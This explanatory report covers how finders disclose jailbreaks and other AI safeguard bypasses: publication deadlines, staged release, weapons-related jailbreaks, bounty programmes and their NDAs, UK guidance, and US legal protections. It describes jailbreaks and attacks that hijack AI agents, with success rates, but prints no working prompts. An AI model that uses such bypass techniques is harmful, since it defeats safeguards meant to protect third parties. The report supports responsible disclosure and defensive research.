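For software bugs, Project Zero's 2025 policy was to publish the technical details as soon as a vendor said it would not issue a patch, along with Project Zero's own assessment of the vendor's answer. It then treated the report as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. Its early-notice list, *Reporting Transparency 2025*, puts reports marked "Won't Fix" or "Working as Intended" in the same table as the fixed ones. The rule may have ended with the new policy of November 2026, because Help Net Security does not list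 it among the three remaining exceptions.

This reasoning applies well to developers that exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. A developer has a weak claim to a security embargo if it says that the behaviour is not a vulnerability and that no change is planned.

The comparison doesn't hold for the harm that publishing can do. Project Zero could publish everything because it rarely disagreed with maintainers about severity, so "won't fix" usually meant that the weakness was minor. A developer may decline a report of a dangerous jailbreak because fixing it is expensive, or because the report went to a team that doesn't handle jailbreaks. The finder should no longer have to wait after a refusal, but printing the working prompts may still be dangerous.

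Developers seem to rarely reject jailbreak reports outright. DeepSeek played down the jailbreak that CERT/CC reported but promised better protections, and Barton-Cooper never got a real answer from xAI. If the answer is unclear or never comes, a finder can set a deadline by writing, for example, "If I don't hear by 1 December that you are working on this, I will assume that you have declined the report and will publish a description without the prompts." This is fair because the developer can get more time by replying that it is working on the problem.

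### Between silence and full release

A finder can publish in stages. The finder of the jailbreak in the invented model Larkfield 2 reported it on 3 November and proposed to publish 90 days later. They could choose among these steps.

| Step | What the finder releases | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a report exists | "Reported to Larkfield on 3 November. Description due on 1 February." | Businesses that use the model and want to ask Larkfield about it |
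| Description of the class | The general kind of weakness, in a sentence or two | Other developers, who can test their own models for it |
| Results without prompts | 62 successes in 100 attempts, the kinds of request affected, and the other models tested | Users and officials comparing models |
| Private access | The working prompts, for people whom the finder has checked | Researchers who want to confirm the result or build a defence |
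| Full release | Prompts, answers and any software | Everyone, including attackers |

An early notice reveals very little. Willis argues that nobody is surprised to learn that complex software has a weakness, and nobody will be surprised that a chatbot has a jailbreak. Project Zero still updates its list, *Reporting Transparency*, where one entry shows only that Apple received a report about macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Anthropic's own ledger reveals less. Until Anthropic tells the maintainer, an entry contains only a date and a hash, a short string that can later prove what the report contained. Anthropic adds the severity once it has sent the report, and the project's name when the disclosure period closes. A hash protects the secret better, but it puts no pressure on anyone, because readers can't tell whose software is at fault.

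Describing the class of flaw is riskier for a language model than for ordinary software. An attacker who reads that a program mishandles memory still has to find the faulty code and write an exploit. Jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, so one careless sentence about how a jailbreak works may be enough for a reader to recreate it. The finder can test the description by giving it to a capable colleague who hasn't seen the prompts. If the colleague can write a working jailbreak within an hour, the description is too detailed.

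Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw the line at about the third step. They would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period. Private access, such as the restricted archive for *Unvalidated Trust*, can make up for some of what such an account leaves out, but somebody has to check each applicant, and every copy can leak. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have left the general question unsettled. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they say more research is needed on subjects including how public and open disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses should be.

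### Does publishing an unfixed behaviour do more good than harm?

How long a finder should wait depends largely on who gets hurt. When a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the likely victim is the person asking. Publishing a clear example lets people protect themselves by checking doses elsewhere, and hardly anyone would want to copy it. The same is true of a hiring tool that marks down one group of applicants, because employers can stop using it. For behaviours like these, a long embargo mainly protects the developer's reputation. A few weeks gives the developer a fair chance to check the result and prepare a warning, but the finder has little reason to wait 90 days for a fix that may never arrive.

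With a jailbreak, the user wants the harmful answer, and the victims are other people who may never have used the model. A public warning doesn't help those victims directly, but it can help businesses add their own filters, let rival developers test their models, and show officials that a company's claims about its safeguards are too strong. Carlini and colleagues add that a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that malicious people will probably find the simple ones themselves.

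Project Zero has made the most detailed case that publishing unfixed weaknesses does little harm. It usually releases only one part of what an attacker needs, and turning that part into a working attack takes time and skill. Anyone with that skill could probably find another weakness without help. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline, so attackers have little time to use the weakness.

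Little of this holds for a universal jailbreak. The prompt may be the whole attack, and someone with no technical skill can copy it. If no fix is coming, the danger continues indefinitely. Project Zero itself says that attackers who reuse published weaknesses prefer those that need little further work, such as design flaws, and a working jailbreak needs almost none. Project Zero's argument was about software, and it predates the team's conclusion that language models had made exploitation much faster.

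A finder can usually get most of the benefit of publication by publishing only facts about the weakness, such as its existence, how often it works and how the developer responded. The arguments against publication are strongest for the prompts, which can be left out. This makes the report somewhat less credible, because readers have to trust the result unless an independent researcher has confirmed it. Arranging that confirmation during the embargo is therefore worthwhile.

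This compromise puts less pressure on the developer. A company can ignore a table of success rates more easily than a prompt that thousands of people are trying. Some finders will conclude that only full release gets results, and they may sometimes be right. But full release puts people at risk who had no say in it, so a finder should first try a public notice, a coordinator and a second deadline.

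### Chemical and biological weapons content

A finder should not publish working prompts for a jailbreak that produces real help with chemical or biological weapons, even if the deadline has passed and the developer has done nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who generally want much more openness, agree that publishing a powerful jailbreak is unsafe, because others could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. They cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks, and that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

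The rediscovery figures support this caution. If the chance of rediscovery is 1% a day, there is still a 41% chance on day 90 that nobody else has found the jailbreak. That matters little if the jailbreak only produces chapters of a novel, but a great deal if the answers could help someone kill thousands of people, especially since the first person to rediscover it is more likely to be a hobbyist than someone able to build a weapon.

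The prompts and the answers also need different treatment. A prompt becomes less dangerous once every affected developer has blocked it, although it may keep working on downloaded copies of open-weight models. Accurate instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous even after developers fix their models. The finder should therefore never publish such answers, and should send a developer only as much of them as its staff need to confirm the problem.

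A deadline is still useful in these cases, but if the developer misses it, the finder should report the problem privately to more people. After a week or two without action, the finder can go to a coordinator or a government body that works on such weapons, and to other developers whose models respond to the same prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to allow these reports. The finder can also say publicly that the developer has received a serious report and not dealt with it. Barton-Cooper did roughly this after his report to xAI. He named the company and the kind of weapon but didn't reveal how the jailbreak worked.

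## Do bounties pay for known weaknesses, and on what terms?

Most bug bounties pay nothing for another example of a known weakness. The main exceptions are 0DIN and private programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI offers up to $50,000, and Anthropic up to $35,000, for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons. 0DIN buys jailbreaks of many developers' models but pays much less. All three restrict what finders may publish, and those who accept payment may have to stay silent until the weakness is fixed, or even after that.

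### What a bounty buys

In a bug bounty, a developer lists the kinds of bug it wants to hear about and pays whoever first reports each bug. OpenAI's programme, launched in 2023, offered $200 to $20,000, depending on severity. Paying only the first finder makes sense for ordinary software, because the developer needs to hear about a bug only once. If it paid everyone, a finder could share a bug with friends and they could all claim the reward.

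The rule works only if the developer can tell whether two reports describe the same bug. If two people report that a website shows them other customers' invoices, an engineer can trace both reports to one missing check. Jailbreaks are harder to compare. Suppose one finder reports a trick on Monday and another reports a reworded version on Tuesday. If the developer pays for each wording, somebody will write a program to produce 100 of them, and at $500 each the developer will spend $50,000 to learn about one trick. If it pays only for the trick, Tuesday's finder gets nothing, even though their wording may still work after the developer blocks Monday's.

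A developer could apply its fix for the first report and pay for the second only if the attack it describes still works. This is fair when the fix is thorough. If the fix blocks only the first report's exact wording, every trivial rewording will earn a reward, though the expense would at least give the developer a reason to build a better filter.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty partly because it can't easily devise rules on duplicates that fit its "first reporter wins" approach, its staff write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. They add that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and that removing them all may be infeasible. An endless supply is a good reason not to pay a fixed sum for each jailbreak, but a weaker reason to pay nothing, because a developer can limit the number of prizes or pay less as similar reports arrive.

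A developer can also refuse to pay for a report because it already knew about the problem. Google (2023) ruled out rewards for such issues when it extended its bounty to generative AI, and the rule still applied in March 2025. Unlike a duplicate, which another outsider reported first, a known issue may be one that the developer's own staff found, and the finder usually can't check. Google's rule is also unclear about whether knowing about a class of problem counts as knowing about every instance. If it does, hardly any jailbreak could earn a reward, even in a programme that accepted them. A finder should therefore explain how the new example differs from published ones. If the developer still answers "known issue", the finder can ask when it first recorded the issue and whether the planned fix also stops the new example.

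Most jailbreak reports to Google never reach that stage, because the dedicated AI bounty it started in October 2025 excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* give different maximum rewards, probably because one of them counts bonuses. The bounty pays if an attacker's instructions make Google's AI leak a user's emails or take another harmful action, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that compares the three companies' programmes.

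After the first year of AI bounties, Google planned to give grants to chosen researchers, who would help it work out how to judge the impact of jailbreaks and recognise duplicates. A grant pays for the work even if somebody else finds the same thing, so it suits research on a class of jailbreaks better than a bounty does. But grants go to researchers Google has chosen, so they don't help someone who finds a jailbreak by accident.

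### OpenAI's rules since 2023

OpenAI's first bounty did not cover the behaviour of its models. Bugcrowd, the platform that runs the bounty, explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). By July 2024, OpenAI had added that it might, in very limited cases, reward academic research on model safety if the researchers emailed it their paper. An academic paper on a class of jailbreaks therefore had a small chance of payment, but a report of a single jailbreak was still ineligible.

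The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March, pays for some findings that are not security vulnerabilities. It mainly covers AI agents. OpenAI pays if an attacker's text, such as text on a web page, can reliably hijack someone's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful. It also pays for agents that take prohibited actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, for answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and for ways to evade an account ban. It does not pay for general content bypasses, such as a jailbreak that makes the model swear or repeat something anyone could find with a search engine.

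OpenAI may make an exception for other flaws if they offer "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few flaws are likely to meet both conditions. The chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller offers a direct path to harm, but "train the model to be more careful" is not a discrete step. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI saying it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". The finder could instead suggest that the chatbot show a checked dosage table whenever someone asks about that painkiller. But ITPro also reports that an attacker must be able to abuse the issue, and nobody is attacking the person who asks about a dose. The finder could ask for a bounty with little effort, but would probably not get one.

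#### The 50% rule

OpenAI requires the hijacking of an agent to succeed at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls this threshold far too high, because one success can do a lot of damage. For example, an attack with a 20% success rate would hijack about 200 of every 1,000 agents that read the attacker's page, but it would not qualify.

Some threshold does help the staff who check reports. Google's reviewers write that when they can't reproduce a behaviour, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour appears only about once in a hundred attempts. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 20% of the time, 14 attempts give a better than 95% chance. That is little extra work for a serious finding, so OpenAI could lower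 the threshold fairly easily.

A finder whose success rate is close to 50% also needs some luck. If the true rate is exactly 50% and a reviewer makes 20 attempts, there is about a 41% chance that fewer than ten will succeed. According to the forum post, however, OpenAI's detailed rules allow high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the finder can show that the result was not a fluke. A serious attack with a lower success rate is therefore still worth submitting, along with the number of attempts and evidence of the harm.

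#### How much OpenAI has paid

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which summarises a SecurityWeek article. DIGIT reports a maximum of $100,000 for ordinary security bugs. A finder who can honestly describe a safety problem as a security breach has good reason to try the security bounty first, though OpenAI may move a report between the two.

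When *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared, OpenAI had rewarded only six safety findings, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023. The safety programme was much newer, so a smaller total is unsurprising. The forum post suggests that the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects, or why.

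### Programmes that pay for jailbreaks

Three programmes pay for new jailbreaks even though jailbreaks are a well-known class of weakness. OpenAI (2026) set the latest terms of its biology bounty on 9 July, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives that company's terms as of March. Mozilla's 0DIN last changed its terms on 2 October 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
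| What it pays for | Universal jailbreaks that pass a biosafety challenge | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Many kinds of weakness, including ordinary jailbreaks |
| Models | GPT-5.6 since 28 July | Anthropic's latest and most advanced model | Widely used models from many developers |
| Maximum reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | $15,000, but much less for most jailbreaks |
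| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Most adults with an account |
| Confidentiality | Agreement required | Agreement required | Until 0DIN publishes, if it buys the finding |

#### OpenAI's biology challenge

OpenAI avoids much of the argument about duplicates by setting a test. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to write a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from an empty conversation and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts. A jailbreak that got nine answers could earn only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

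This arrangement limits the cost and makes clear what counts as success, so the developer doesn't have to decide how closely one jailbreak resembles another. But OpenAI learns less about jailbreaks that work well on other subjects.

In 2025, people could join by invitation or application, and applicants had to describe their record and submit a 150-word plan. The later version for GPT-5.5 had five questions, covered the model only in OpenAI's Codex desktop app, and was due to run for about three months. In July 2026, OpenAI turned it into a permanent private programme with rolling applications and doubled the main reward to $50,000. The programme stopped covering GPT-5.5 after 27 July, so a universal jailbreak found in that model after that date would not qualify, even if people were still using the model.

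#### Anthropic's narrower subject and larger reward

In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a higher maximum of $25,000 for a test of filters that the company had not yet released. That test ended on 18 May. The current maximum is $35,000, but Anthropic now asks mainly for detailed information about biological threats. A finder with a jailbreak for nuclear or chemical questions should ask whether it still qualifies.

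Accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the latest filters. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It uses a private rubric and has sole discretion over the result, so participants can't work out beforehand how much a finding will earn.

The jailbreak must be new to earn a reward. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks seen on social media or other public sites, if the jailbreaks draw out information about biological threats. The public form for these reports did not promise payment, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Accepting them is sensible because a jailbreak that thousands of people can read may be more urgent than one known only to its finder, but the person who reports it may not be paid.

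#### 0DIN's shared rewards

0DIN will buy a weakness in one company's model without that company's involvement. As of June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other developers, and priced a jailbreak at $500 to $1,000. Under the October terms, a jailbreak can be rated high severity, which pays up to $5,000. The top reward of $15,000 is for findings such as a way to copy a closed model's weights.

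A finder can first send 0DIN a short description without the method. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the finding is in scope and roughly what it might pay, and the finder can then decide whether to send the rest. This lets finders avoid giving away a jailbreak that turns out to be out of scope. 0DIN also lists exclusions for individual models. For most Claude models, for instance, it won't buy a jailbreak that only produces information about illegal drugs.

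0DIN pays for some duplicates. If several people submit the same low-severity jailbreak, the first gets the full reward, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth. Later finders are credited but not paid. For more serious weaknesses, people who report within seven days of the first submission share one reward. These rules limit the cost and make it matter less who reports first. 0DIN still has to decide which jailbreaks are the same, so it has solved only part of Google's problem.

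The finding must also be unpublished and affect the latest generation of a model. This rules out well-known jailbreaks that still work, though a new jailbreak of a known kind can qualify.

After agreeing a purchase, 0DIN looks for a contact in the developer's security.txt file and, if there is none, tries addresses such as security@ and support@. It sends an overview and provides the full report only if the developer asks, so a developer that never replies may never learn how the jailbreak works. If the weakness is in an application built on a model and three attempts at contact over two weeks fail, 0DIN would publish within 30 days. A developer that replies gets up to 120 days to fix the application. If the weakness is in the model itself, 0DIN publishes only once it decides that the weakness no longer matters much for mainstream models.

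Someone who sells 0DIN a jailbreak has to keep the details confidential until 0DIN publishes them, which may never happen if developers can't or won't fix the problem. A $500 bounty may not be worth that restriction to a finder who cares more about warning people.

### Confidentiality agreements

Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). OpenAI still required an NDA in July 2026. Anthropic lets participants say that its programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal the test questions, details of the filters, information about the models, or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones".

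These terms are a particular problem when a jailbreak also works on competitors' models. Anthropic's published terms contain no exception for warning other developers, so a participant who wants to warn them should ask for permission in writing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think both companies' agreements leave this legally unclear. It is also unclear whether someone in both programmes could submit the same jailbreak to each and collect both rewards.

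The same restriction applies to officials. A government testing institute might want to know that one technique defeats several companies' safeguards, but a participant would need permission to tell it. Participants agree that Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely, so the company decides who learns about a failure of its own product.

If participants can't describe even the jailbreaks that developers have fixed, the public can't count them or measure how long the fixes took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. They also report that NDAs have spread through bug bounties in ordinary cybersecurity, where legal scholars and researchers have criticised them for weakening coordinated disclosure.

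An agreement may also discourage skilled people from taking part. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when payment isn't certain. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 challenge, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that a participant whose submission failed would have no recourse. Someone could spend weeks on a jailbreak, earn nothing and still be unable to discuss it. Complaints on a forum don't show how many good researchers stay away, however.

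#### The case for secrecy

Secrecy before a fix is easy to defend when a jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon. It also makes sense to protect the test questions and the details of the filters, because the questions show what a developer considers dangerous and knowing how a filter works makes it easier to get past.

The rule on resolved jailbreaks is harder to justify, but one argument for it is that a technique Anthropic has blocked may still work on another company's model or on open weights that anyone can download. Publishing the prompt would then be dangerous even though Anthropic's own customers were safe. This is a reason to keep the prompt private, but it also makes it more important to tell the other developers.

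Google shows that a company can pay for reports without controlling what finders publish. To earn a reward, finders must give Google enough time to fix the bug before they publish, but its slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence". Its staff also comment on researchers' drafts. The comparison has limits because Google doesn't buy jailbreaks, and most bugs it buys become harmless once fixed, unlike instructions for making a weapon.

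Paying finders may reduce the risk of leaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier argument by Anthropic that, without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. That is a good reason to pay generously, but not to restrict what honest finders may say after a fix.

#### What narrower agreements would look like

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They also want exceptions that let finders tell governments and other developers whose models share the weakness. The exception for governments could be simple if the agreement named an agency that can handle dangerous material. The exception for developers needs more care, because anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and call themselves a developer. An agreement could list the companies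 that a finder may contact directly and leave the rest to a coordinator.

The proposal to publish grading rules matters more in a private bounty than elsewhere, because a participant who disagrees with a grade can't show the finding to anyone else. But a very detailed rubric for biological answers could reveal what a weapon-maker still needs to know, so the developer could publish the grade levels and general criteria, and let an independent biologist see the model answers under an agreement.

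Until the terms change, anyone who already has a jailbreak should ask before joining a private programme whether the agreement covers work done before signing, and whether they may tell other developers, a coordinator and the government. If they may not, an unpaid report may be the better choice. For example, Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing but requires no NDA.

### The UK's principles for bypass programmes

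*From bugs to bypasses*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute, considers how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure methods suit AI safeguards. It distinguishes Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes, which pay for reports, from Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, which only receive them. A bypass is any way past a safeguard, including jailbreaks and attacks that hijack an agent.

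In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe says developers should first have a mature process for managing security and handling reports. Otherwise they may mishandle the bypasses that people send them. The agencies based their advice partly on the NCSC's existing disclosure guidance and partly on the institute's experience of judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in which people attacked AI agents.

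Infosecurity Magazine lists three principles for the programmes. The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. It should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before the programme opens. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one an identifier and providing tools to copy and share a conversation.

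The internal review would reduce the number of finders who hear "we already knew". It can't remove weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix, but a developer could record them before it opens the programme and tell participants which ones won't earn a reward. Giving each conversation an identifier would help with the reproduction problems that Google's staff describe, because engineers could look up the exact model version and settings.

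The agencies don't settle how open a programme should be. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes their view that open programmes bring in more varied reports, while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. The agencies suggest a hybrid, in which anyone can take part but trusted testers get extra access. Parsons is chief operating officer of Intigriti, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, so he stands to gain if they become more common. But he describes a useful middle option, a programme open to every researcher registered on a platform, with an identity check if necessary.

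A hybrid would suit jailbreaks well. A pharmacist who came across one could report it without applying first, while vetted specialists worked on the biological questions. Anthropic already has a public form for universal biological jailbreaks alongside its private bounty, so it would mainly need to pay for good reports that arrive through the form. The agencies warn that checking all the reports could take a lot of work, and they leave open what incentives to offer. Parsons agrees that nobody has established a going rate for bypasses.

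### Do bounties improve safeguards?

There is some evidence that paid reports lead to fixes, but very little about jailbreaks. In the first year of its AI bounty, Google received over 140 reports and paid a little over $50,000 in rewards. About one in six reports, or roughly 23, led a product team to make a change. That rate was similar to the rate for Google's other bounties, which suggests that AI reports are no less useful than ordinary ones. By October 2025, Google had paid over $430,000 for AI reports. It excluded jailbreaks throughout, so these results don't show that paying for them would work equally well.

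Private testing by governments has produced clearer results. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI changed its products, filters and enforcement in response. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. The center's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

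These cases show that outside testers can find problems worth fixing, but not that bounty hunters would find the same ones. The UK testers could use versions of the models without the usual refusals and read the monitoring system's reasoning. Bounty hunters normally get much less access. The testers also worked closely with OpenAI's engineers, which probably sped up the fixes.

The AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that safeguards had improved but that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way (UKTN, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*, 2025). Bounties may have contributed to the improvement, but so may better training, stronger filters and the institute's own tests. The UK agencies caution that having a bypass programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

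A developer could get better evidence by measuring how long skilled testers need to find a new universal jailbreak before and after it acts on a batch of bounty reports. If the time rises from two hours to twenty, the reports have probably helped block a whole class of jailbreaks. If it barely changes, the developer has been paying to block individual examples. Comparing paid and unpaid reports in the same way would also show whether the money attracts better findings or just more of them.

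## What does the law protect, and what does it require?

Someone who tests a hosted model for jailbreaks risks losing their account, and no US law clearly protects them. Lawsuits and prosecutions seem much less likely, though possessing some kinds of output is a crime whatever the reason. Developers have few legal duties when they receive a report. The EU and Californian reporting rules mostly apply after harm has happened, so a developer that learns of a dangerous behaviour nobody has misused can usually keep the report private.

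### Account bans and contract claims

To use a hosted model, a finder has to accept terms of service, including a usage policy that lists what users may not ask for. These policies forbid much more than the law does. A finder who asks a chatbot for malware to see whether it refuses breaks the same rule as a criminal who wants the malware. The developer can then close the account or sue for breach of contract.

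*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies of seven developers and reports that four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, whose tests had found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". He got no warning or refund, and replacing accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars. The paper leaves out most of the other cases to protect the researchers involved, so outsiders can't check them.

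The risk of a ban also weakens the evidence in reports. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that campaigns for legal protection for security research, quoted a jailbreak study that was limited to "a small experiment" because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. A finder who loses access after 20 attempts can give only a very rough failure rate. Many researchers test downloaded models instead, since nobody can suspend a copy on their own computer, but those tests don't show how a hosted product behaves with its filters in place.

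Longpre and colleagues describe suspensions, not lawsuits, against people who tested models. A developer that sued over a harmless jailbreak might struggle to prove much loss. But the finder would still need a lawyer, and some terms of service sound threatening. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed somebody's intellectual property and cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

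### Hacking and copyright law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Companies can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Someone who tries a jailbreak through their own account is using a model they were allowed to use, so the CFAA probably doesn't apply. Their position is weaker if the jailbreak exposes other customers' data or if they open a new account under another name after a ban.

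Developers may not read the law so generously. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI claimed that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI said this in its defense and brought no claim under the CFAA, but a finder could reasonably take the accusation as a warning.

Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *Policy Pulse* notes that this policy doesn't bind courts, states or companies that sue. The policy also may not cover research on model behaviour, because it defines security research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". That clearly includes testing whether a chatbot leaks invoices, but probably not whether it recommends dangerous doses. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal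 officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

#### The 2024 copyright decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption to let researchers study bias in generative AI. Academics, HackerOne and others wanted it to cover research on harmful outputs more generally.

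The head of the Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted her advice in full in October 2024. But her reasoning in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) mostly favours finders. She thought the research probably didn't infringe copyright and was unlikely to involve section 1201 at all. Someone who persuades a chatbot to ignore its safeguards gets a different answer, but may never gain access to the model itself. Two bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray locks opposed the exemption and similarly argued that defeating a safeguard gives no extra access to the copyrighted work.

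She also found that the harm to researchers came from companies' control over their own services. This seems right, because a copyright exemption can't reopen a suspended account. The decision doesn't settle the law. The Office called the evidence thin and left open whether models are copyrightable, and a court could disagree with its reading of section 1201. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Register suggested legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. *Policy Pulse* predicts that researchers will request the exemption again in the next round in 2027.

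Legal protection also depends on where the finder lives. British campaigners quoted in *Policy Pulse* in May 2026 complained that the UK still had no statutory defence for security researchers, while Australia, Belgium, France, Germany and several other countries offered some protection.

### What a safe harbour promises

A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that good-faith research within stated limits will not be punished. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two such promises.

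Under the legal promise, the developer would not sue anyone who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 of the DMCA, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research. If somebody else sued, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Under the technical promise, the developer would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal when it did, and restore any accounts it had wrongly suspended.

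Criminals could claim to be researchers, so the proposal is to judge people afterwards by what they did. Someone who used a jailbreak to write malware and never reported the jailbreak would have broken the rules and lost the protection. That works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but a developer has to decide about a suspicious account while the requests are arriving. A finder's requests can look exactly like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A finder without an institution would have to rely on the appeal.

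They also object to safe harbours that let the developer decide whether somebody acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in 2024. A finder who has embarrassed a company would depend on that company's opinion of their motives. The proposal had some effect before it was published, as OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft.

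#### Security promises and jailbreaks

Most safe harbours are worded for software security, the field they grew out of. IBM (2025), for example, protects people who test in good faith for "a security flaw or vulnerability". A finder who reports that a chatbot writes malware could argue that this is a security flaw, but a developer that excludes jailbreaks from its security programme could disagree. It is even harder to argue that bias in a hiring tool is a security flaw. Anthropic's disclosure policy has the same problem because, according to CyberScoop, it defines good-faith research as testing for the sole purpose of finding a reportable vulnerability.

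HackerOne (2026) launched a separate safe harbour for AI research on 20 January, which organisations that run programmes on its platform can adopt as written. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is wide enough to include jailbreaks, dangerous advice and bias. An organisation that adopts it waives any restrictions in its terms that would interfere with such research, and promises not to sue the finder or report them to anyone, even if they bypassed technical protections. The finder can lose protection by demanding payment before revealing the finding, or by using the research to build a competing product.

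This is much better for finders than a security-only promise, but it has gaps. It applies only to the adopting organisation's own systems, so someone who tries one jailbreak on five companies' models needs five promises. It also lacks the appeal for suspended accounts that Longpre and colleagues wanted. HackerOne turns on its security safe harbour by default for new programmes, but each organisation has to choose the AI one. Adopting it doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could display the AI badge and still refuse jailbreak reports. It is unclear whether the promise would then protect someone who sent one, so a finder should ask in writing before testing. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but customers don't necessarily adopt the AI terms. Those that do have a badge on their programme page.

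### Illegal content and other limits

A developer can give up its own right to sue, but it can't bind a prosecutor or another company. Longpre and colleagues accept that their proposed promise would protect researchers only from civil claims. Even under HackerOne's wording, someone else could tell the police about the research.

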